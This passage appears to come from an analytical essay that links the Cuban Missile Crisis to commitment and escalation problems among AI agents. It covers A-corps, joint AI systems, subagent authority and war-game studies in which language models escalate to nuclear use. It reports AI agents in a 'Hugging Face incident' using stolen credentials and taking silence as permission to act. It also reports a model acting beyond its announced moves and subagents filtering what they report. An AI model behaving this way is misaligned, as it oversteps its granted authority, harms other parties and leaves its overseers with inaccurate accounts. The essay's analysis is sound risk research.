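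Arbel and colleagues propose an "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, that combines records, signatures and money. It would be a legal person, owned by humans and run by AI systems, that could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its contracts would remain in force after the instances that made them had stopped running, just as a company remains bound by a contract after the employee who signed it has left.

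An A-corp's owners would give its main key to a managing AI, which could issue tokens with narrower powers to subagents. One subagent might be allowed to inspect network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. A public registry would record who could commit the company, for what purposes, up to what amount and until what date. Before making a deal, B could check a subagent's token against the registry in a fraction of a second. The check would fail if the deal exceeded the subagent's authority.

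Once a valid token has approved a deal, the A-corp can't escape it by claiming that a subagent exceeded its instructions. This rule removes the excuse that makes involuntary defection hard to distinguish from voluntary defection. It also gives the managing AI a strong reason to be careful about whom it trusts. If its goals are self-referring, it may refuse to share the main key even with an exact copy of itself, because the copy would spend the company's money on its own success. Investigators could use the signatures to trace a token to whoever issued it.

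The proposal is most convincing for ordinary commerce, where courts can seize property. Suppose an A-corp could gain 20 towards its goals by breaking a contract, and would lose assets worth 30 if a court ruled against it. It would have reason to keep the contract only if it thought its chance of losing in court was above two-thirds. If it had assets of only 15, even the certainty of losing them wouldn't deter it. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, which normally protects the owners' other wealth, although courts could reach that wealth in cases such as fraud. They also note that an owner might pay out the company's assets as dividends and close it down. For a promise that must last for years, B would be wise to ask for a deposit held by a third party.

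The A-corp is less useful for promises not to do something. Legally, an A-corp has acted only if its certificate appears on the action. This is a sensible test of whether it has signed a contract, but a subagent that attacks B's network is unlikely to present a certificate. B would have to prove the A-corp's connection to the attack by other means, and the Hugging Face agents' use of stolen credentials suggests that this could be difficult. A stolen A-corp key would create the opposite problem by making the company responsible for a deal it never meant to make.

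Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration won't be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never had a chance to check its credentials, and criminals may prefer to deal with anonymous agents. They would eventually require AI agents to register before taking significant actions, and require businesses to check for registration. They point out that much of the technology already exists, since web browsers verify websites' identities in a similar way. The legal idea also has precedents in states such as Wyoming and Tennessee, which recognize organizations that govern themselves partly through software.

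A more serious objection is that an AI system might keep its promises only until it is strong enough to break them. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts could confiscate a misbehaving A-corp's assets, and that other A-corps would help defend a legal order they profit from. This is plausible while the courts are stronger than any single A-corp. But it doesn't help in the cases that worried Fearon, where neither side answers to a higher authority. If A is about to become too powerful for any court to punish, B must still choose between trusting A and acting first.

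### One joint system instead of two

If two AI systems can't make believable promises to each other, their developers could avoid the problem by building one system together. In an article for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Torges compares this with building separate but compatible systems, for instance by agreeing to train them similarly for negotiations. He tentatively prefers a joint system because it would remove the need for the AI systems to bargain with each other, as long as every relevant developer took part, and because he thinks the developers would find the agreement much harder to break.

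Torges also argues that developers should start early. They know less than their future AI systems will about which arrangement would favour them, so they have less to fight over, but they can see that they would all lose from a catastrophic conflict.

A joint system would still have to serve developers who want different things. Suppose A's developer and B's developer each hold a key, and nobody can change the system's goals without both keys. Each developer is then a veto player, so neither can undo the original bargain alone if it changes its mind. But if the system turns out to have a dangerous flaw, either developer could block the repair. The developers might agree in advance that either of them can shut the system down, but then either could threaten a shutdown to get better terms.

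Separate systems would avoid some of these difficulties, but their compatibility might not last. Torges notes that even the same training procedure can produce incompatible ways of bargaining because of random differences at the start of training. The developers would probably have to retest the systems together whenever any developer introduced a new model.

Torges suspects that developers may choose separate systems anyway, because merging two organizations is expensive and running the merged one is complicated. He knows of no case in which organizations merged, or built one system instead of several, to solve a coordination problem of this kind. He is more hopeful if there are only a few private developers who all take the danger seriously, but he expects competing national projects to be much more reluctant. Even a joint system would probably run as many instances, so its developers would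 still need to ensure that a promise made by one instance bound the others.

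## How does internal division change the risk of escalation?

By 27 October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev were both looking for a way out of the missile crisis. That day, with no order from either leader, Soviet officers shot down an American plane without their commander's approval, an American pilot strayed over Soviet territory, and a Soviet submarine captain may have called for his nuclear torpedo to be readied.

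Internal division can cause escalation when routines keep running, when local units act on their own, when the people who decide don't suffer the consequences, or when bad news doesn't reach them. It can also prevent escalation if several people must consent to an attack.

### Routines that kept running

On 23 October, McNamara told the Navy to signal Soviet submarines to surface and identify themselves. The signals were practice depth charges about the size of hand grenades. When McNamara explained this to the ExCom the next morning, according to Robert Kennedy's notes, the president put his hand to his face and clenched his fist. Washington didn't know that each of the four submarines heading for Cuba carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb (Burr and Blanton, *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, 2002).

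The Navy had written a message explaining that ships would drop "four or five harmless explosive sound signals", and the State Department sent the procedure to the Soviet foreign ministry. But the submarine commanders later said they never received it, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a non-governmental group that publishes declassified documents. An American captain who had hunted one of the submarines accepted that the charges might have sounded very different to its crew. McNamara had approved the procedure, but nobody in Washington decided when a destroyer would drop explosives beside a nuclear-armed submarine.

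Barry Posen's *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) explains why such operations are dangerous. Conventional forces on an ordinary mission can threaten an opponent's nuclear weapons, and the opponent may then feel pressure to use them. Posen wrote mainly about a war in Europe, in which Western navies would have hunted Soviet submarines. In inadvertent escalation, people take each step deliberately but don't foresee its effect on the other side. Accidental escalation, by contrast, starts with a malfunction, a mistake or an unauthorized act.

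Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) used American military archives to compare two theories of accidents. According to the optimistic theory, organizations can run dangerous technology safely if they have backups, train constantly and learn from their errors. According to the pessimistic theory, which Sagan took from the sociologist Charles Perrow, serious accidents will eventually happen if a system's parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to intervene. Sagan concluded that the pessimistic theory fitted the history of American nuclear weapons better.

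Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) retells one of his examples, from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. When American forces went on alert, an Atlas intercontinental missile there was ready for a test launch. The Air Force launched it as planned on 26 October, although crews at the same base had been fitting nuclear warheads to other missiles. A Soviet observer would have had trouble telling the test from an attack.

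A test also misled the Americans. Radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. According to Aspects of History's *Nuclear Near Misses*, the system was running a test tape just as a satellite came over the horizon in the direction of Cuba. Testing radar and tracking satellites are each sensible, but doing both at once caused the false alarm.

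Some surprising movements in a crisis are deliberate, rather than the result of a routine that someone forgot to stop. The Soviet submarine B-88 left its base on 28 October, the day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, with orders to attack Pearl Harbor if war broke out. It arrived on 10 November. Moscow ordered it home four days later, then cancelled the order the same day. Burr and Blanton take the reversal as a sign that Moscow thought the crisis wasn't over, so bureaucratic inertia probably doesn't explain the whole voyage.

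AI systems could run into the same trouble much faster. Suppose A and B both use AI agents to defend their networks, and each agent is instructed to answer any interference with 20 per cent more force than it received. At one reply a minute, the force after ten minutes is 1.2<sup>10</sup>, or about six, times what it was at the start. Each developer may have tested its rule in isolation and found it mild. A limit on what the agents can do without approval would stop the spiral, provided someone is available to approve or refuse their requests.

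### The incidents of 27 October

Two Soviet generals in Cuba, Stepan Grechko and Leonid Garbuz, went ahead with shooting down Major Rudolf Anderson's U-2 without the decision they needed from Issa Pliyev, who commanded all the Soviet forces there. The plane had been over Cuba for more than an hour, photographing Soviet forces near the American base at Guantánamo. Grechko was in charge of air defence, and his unit commanders were pressing him to fire. According to HistoryNet, the generals telephoned Pliyev, who had kidney disease, and an aide told them he was unavailable. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he had gone to rest after a sleepless night. A report to Khrushchev from Malinovsky, the Soviet defence minister, is dated the next morning.

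Kennedy described the shootdown as an escalation by Moscow, and Paul Nitze, an assistant defence secretary, said "They've fired the first shot", according to Space Daily. Both men were treating the Soviet Union as a unitary actor. They had some reason to do so. The National Security Archive's *The Shootdown of Major Anderson* (2008) reports that American listening posts had tracked the Soviet air defences switching on beforehand, and switching on a whole network looks like a central decision. But the Americans, though they could detect the radars, couldn't tell how senior an officer had given the order to fire.

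The generals were not rebelling when they used their own judgement, since they had a military reason to act and had asked for permission but received no answer. An AI subagent that loses contact with its orchestrator must also decide whether to act without an answer. If its instructions treat silence as refusal, an enemy can paralyse it by cutting the connection, but if they treat silence as consent, an ordinary network failure gives every subagent the authority to attack. One agent in the Hugging Face incident chose this second, riskier rule for itself when it took 40 seconds of silence as permission, and participation in the incident spread within hours.

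Meanwhile, Captain Charles Maultsby had lost his way on a U-2 flight to the North Pole. He crossed into Soviet airspace over the Chukotka Peninsula, opposite Alaska, and Soviet fighters chased him. The Air Force did not tell Kennedy or McNamara for an hour and a quarter, according to the National Security Archive (2008). The American interceptors sent to protect him carried nuclear missiles, which the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation says their pilots could have fired at their own discretion. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that Moscow could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

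The route is no longer in doubt, because the journalist Michael Dobbs found a map of it in the National Archives. But in 2008 the Air Force still classified the incident as top secret, so outsiders could not fully check what its officers knew and when.

### What happened on submarine B-59?

The best-known incident of that day is also the least certain. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) gives the usual version but warns that the details are controversial. In that version, a captain could launch his nuclear torpedo only if all three senior officers on board agreed. Valentin Savitsky, the captain of B-59, gave the order and one other officer agreed, but Vasily Arkhipov refused. If this account is right, Arkhipov's veto prevented a nuclear attack.

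The story became public through Vadim Orlov, who headed the submarine's radio intercept unit. He recalled that Savitsky, exhausted and furious from the depth charges, ordered the crew to ready the torpedo because he couldn't reach Moscow. Arkhipov calmed him down, and the submarine surfaced. Burr and Blanton call this account controversial and report that the other submarine commanders didn't believe Savitsky would have given such an order.

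Arkhipov later described a dangerous moment after the submarine surfaced. In a 1997 talk translated by the National Security Archive (2022), he recalled planes 20 to 30 metres overhead, powerful searchlights and more than 300 shells. He said a captain blinded by the lights could have ordered an emergency dive without stopping to think. He didn't say what Savitsky had ordered or mention his own part in calming him.

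Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, said in 2012 that Savitsky did call for a dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but that a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, so the order never reached the torpedo officer. Neither Ketov nor the other men who say Savitsky gave the order saw the exchange on the conning tower.

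According to The American Scholar, the historian Serhii Plokhy describes two alarms, one before the submarine surfaced and one after. But Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis* notes that he doesn't confirm the famous vote.

Even the rules for using the torpedoes are unclear. According to the National Security Archive, the captains had oral instructions to fire if an American attack holed the hull. On another submarine, B-130, a security officer told the captain that he couldn't arm the torpedo without permission from headquarters. The Maritime Executive's *Cuban Missile Crisis When Soviet Subs Nearly Used Nuclear Arms* describes the instructions as vague and says only a designated officer carried the keys needed to load the weapon. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concludes that unreliable communications and faulty equipment might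 have led captains to consider using nuclear weapons more than once.

The captain of B-130, Nikolai Shumkov, had ordered his crew to prepare the torpedoes in order to impress the Communist Party's political officer. After hearing that the security officer had fainted, he told his subordinates that he had no intention of using the nuclear torpedo, because it would destroy their submarine too. An outside observer who detected the preparations could easily have mistaken them for a threat to the United States.

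The B-59 incident is therefore good evidence that a frightened captain came close to a terrible mistake, but weaker evidence that a voting rule stopped him. A calm colleague and a blocked stairway may have mattered more than the rule.

### Leaders who don't pay for a war

A government can also escalate when everyone obeys orders, if the people giving them have more to gain and less to lose than the country does. In *Political Bias and War* (2007), the economists Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli compared a leader's ratio of risk to reward in a war with the whole country's. If the two ratios match and treaties are enforceable, one side can always pay the other enough to avoid fighting. If a leader's ratio is different enough, no payment will prevent the war.

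In the original bargaining example, B as a whole would settle for 30. Suppose that B's decision-makers suffer none of the losses from a war, so that war is worth 40 to them, and that they would also gain 15 from fighting. They would then demand at least 55, leaving A at most 45. A expects 50 from a war, so no deal is acceptable to both sides.

Making the war more painful for B's population wouldn't help, because the deciders don't take that suffering into account. A deal becomes possible only if the deciders' private gain falls below 10, which is A's cost of fighting. Jackson and Morelli also found that when payments are possible, at least one country will choose a biased leader to get better terms. A country can therefore increase its own risk of war by trying to get a better deal.

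The American debate about nuclear safety devices had some of these features. The American Scholar describes how engineers at Sandia National Laboratory wanted to fit safer systems to nuclear weapons. Senior Air Force officers and civilians often opposed this because they feared it would reduce military readiness, but over time the engineers persuaded the Pentagon. The Air Force would have had to answer for lower readiness, while an accidental explosion would have killed many people outside it. The example fits only partly, because an explosion would have killed Air Force crews too and readiness also protected the country.

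An AI instance may bear even less of the harm. If its task is to gain territory today and its run ends tonight, next month's war will not affect it. Whether it cares depends on the goals it learned, but instructions can also give it a stake in the outcome. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) told OpenAI's o4-mini to play a finance executive who had championed a failing division for more than twenty years. The executive held stock options tied to the division and was paying for a divorce and a child's college education. Across 2,000 trials, the model gave the division an average of 69 per cent of a $50 million budget. In a separate test without these personal pressures, it gave about 23 per cent of the money to a failing division it had chosen earlier. The two prompts differed in several ways, so the comparison only roughly indicates how much the private stake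 mattered.

### Bad news on its way up

Leaders can also misjudge a crisis because their subordinates decide what to tell them. In December 1962 the Soviet submarine commanders drafted a report for their superiors in Moscow that described the overwhelming strength of the American forces but omitted the incident on B-59. The National Security Archive infers that the commanders meant to keep the incident secret, and they tried to suppress the story for almost 40 years. A Soviet leader would not have learned from that report how close the crisis had come to nuclear war.

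A subordinate can mislead without lying or hiding an embarrassment. Suppose one of A's subagents finds ten independent signs of B's intentions, three hostile and seven peaceful. Each hostile sign is twice as likely if B is planning an attack, and each peaceful sign is half as likely. If the orchestrator starts with a 10 per cent estimate of an attack and sees all ten signs, it should lower that estimate to about 0.7 per cent. But if the subagent has instructions to report only signs of danger, the orchestrator will see just the three hostile signs and, with no information about the other seven, will raise its estimate to 47 per cent.

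Filtering out bad news is also dangerous, because it can make B too optimistic. If B's subagents report only successful weapons tests, B may reject every deal that A would offer, as it did in the original example.

An orchestrator has a partial remedy that Kennedy lacked, because it can quickly compare a random sample of its subagents' full records with the summaries. This works only if the scaffold keeps the records and the orchestrator decides to check them.

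### Can a committee prevent a mistaken attack?

Many near-disasters went no further because several safeguards would have had to fail together. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that designers build this redundancy into nuclear weapons systems, and that in most past incidents only one or two things went wrong. But it adds that failures were routine and that each one left fewer safeguards in place. A person who stops to ask questions is also a kind of internal division. Aspects of History counts nine cases during the Cold War in which people overrode a system's message to launch a nuclear war.

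Suppose each of five officials independently has a 0.1 probability of favouring a strike during a crisis. If any one of them can order it, the probability of a strike is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41 per cent. If at least three must agree, the probability is 10 × 0.1<sup>3</sup> × 0.9<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.1<sup>4</sup> × 0.9 + 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.9 per cent.

If the five deciders are copies of an AI model whose choices always match, either all of them favour a strike or none does, so the probability of a strike is 10 per cent under both rules. The middle column below shows the probabilities if the five share a single judgement half of the time and decide independently the other half.

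| Who can order a strike? | Independent deciders | Half and half | Identical choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| Any three of the five | 0.9% | 5.4% | 10% |

If each can strike alone, identical copies are much safer than independent officials because there are fewer separate chances of a mistake. But a committee of identical copies gives no more protection than a single copy. A company that uses five instances to check one another may believe it has the protection shown in the first column when its actual protection is closer to that in the last column.

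Vetoes that protect existing policy can also keep an attack going. Suppose a routine procedure has started an attack, and each of five deciders independently has a 30 per cent chance of wanting to stop it. If any one of them can halt it, the probability that it stops is 83 per cent. If at least three must agree, the probability falls to 16 per cent. A committee that is good at preventing attacks can therefore have trouble ending them, unless its rules make stopping easier than starting. But if any one member can also halt a legitimate defence, an enemy can stop that defence by deceiving just one of them.

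### War games with one leader per side

Researchers have tested language models in simulated wars, but they have mostly asked how a single model behaves as a leader or an adviser. In a 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues gave eight AI agents one country each, so no country was internally divided. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the agents chose from 27 options, ranging from negotiating to starting a war, over 14 simulated days. All five models tested escalated, even from neutral starting conditions, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) recounts.

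Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared teams of national security experts with simulated teams in a U.S.-China crisis and found that language models could be more aggressive than the experts. This study came closer to group decision-making, but a model that simulates a whole team differs from several instances with separate information. Hua and colleagues replayed the two world wars with AI agents in a system called WarAgent. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes that work and extends the 2024 method of scoring escalation to other questions, such as the legal risks of a model's military decisions.

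*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used a longer and more detailed game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, including one game for each model against a copy of itself. On every turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced what they would do and then privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

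In 95 per cent of the games, both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, or went further, in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a minimal one. When the models de-escalated, they only reduced the level of violence.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further when it faced a deadline. On a scale where 1,000 meant full nuclear war, its median peak rose from 175 in open-ended games to 900 in games with a time limit. Only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern in a much simpler game, in which each agent could either attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. When the agents knew how many rounds there would be,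 every game ended in an attack, after an average of 1.7 peaceful rounds. A player has no future cooperation to protect in the last round, so it may attack then. Its opponent can foresee this and attack one round earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. An AI instance with a fixed budget also has a deadline, which a government's planners may not have considered when they deployed it.

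Each country in Payne's game had a single leader, but the software occasionally replaced a leader's choice with a more violent action. These replacements represented miscommunication, technical failure or an unauthorized act, and only the affected side knew they were accidents. They caused two of the three cases in which a model reached full nuclear war. In both, GPT-5.2 had chosen either an expanded campaign of nuclear strikes or a step just short of full war. The accidents did so much damage because the model had already escalated most of the way.

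GPT-5.2 also misread Claude, which often did more than it had announced. Payne judges that Claude did this deliberately, but GPT-5.2 suggested that Claude either failed to foresee how others would interpret its choices or could not "reliably control" its own escalation. Kennedy's advisers made the opposite mistake in 1962, when they attributed a local decision to Moscow. A player can know that an opponent might be divided and still not know which of the opponent's actions were intended.

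### What happens when the same model answers five times?

A company that wants several copies to decide together needs to know how often they would disagree. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, provide useful evidence, although they tested a single adviser rather than a committee. Experts in international relations wrote 76 scenarios about nuclear escalation and 75 about related issues such as arms control. Eight models answered every version of each question five times, giving about 380,000 responses. The researchers shuffled the order of the options for each run and changed nothing else.

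In the escalation scenarios, all five answers matched on 43 per cent of the prompts. On 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did this on 13 per cent of prompts, and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 42 per cent. Most of the nuclear choices were threats, and each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its responses.

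These figures show roughly where the copies fall between independent and identical. GLM-4.7 chose a nuclear option 23 per cent of the time. If every run had the same independent 23 per cent chance on every prompt, its five answers would mix nuclear and non-nuclear options on about 73 per cent of prompts, whereas identical copies would never mix them. GLM's answers were mixed on 34 per cent of prompts. The shared weights may not explain all the agreement, because some crises call for a forceful answer more clearly than others, and human advisers would also agree more often about those. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison.

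A committee of copies might therefore provide some protection. About 78 per cent of DeepSeek's nuclear answers came from prompts on which its five runs split between nuclear and non-nuclear options, so a rule requiring all five to choose a nuclear option would have blocked them. It would not have blocked the other 22 per cent, where all five runs chose a nuclear option and a committee would have looked most reassuring.

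Giving copies different instructions, or having them reason in different languages, could make them less alike. Across all eight models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of the answers when the model was advising North Korea and 10 per cent when it was advising the United States. In Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese instead of English. A committee with members working in several languages might disagree more usefully than five copies with the same prompt, though the most cautious language for one model may not be the most cautious for another.

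### When two agents have to agree

The five runs in the nuclear benchmark never saw one another's answers, but members of a real committee talk to each other. Barkett and colleagues studied pairs of o4-mini agents that exchanged three rounds of messages before deciding whether to put more money into a failing division. In half of the 500 trials, one agent decided and the other could only advise. In the rest, the two were peers who had to decide together.

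The pairs with a single decider escalated their investment in 46.2 per cent of trials, and the pairs of equals did so in 99.2 per cent. If two agents each had an independent 46.2 per cent chance of favouring the investment, and either could block it, they would go ahead only about 21 per cent of the time. Adding a second decider therefore seems to have reduced restraint.

The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Barkett and colleagues used one model, which is now old. Their figures for the division's share of the money are also inconsistent, because averages of 46.2 and 99.2 per cent in two groups of nearly equal size cannot produce the reported overall average of 48.7 per cent. Adding money to a failing business is also very different from attacking another country. Even so, the experiment shows how the committee calculation could fail in practice. The calculation assumes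 that each member reaches its own judgement, but a few rounds of friendly discussion may be enough to stop members from judging independently.
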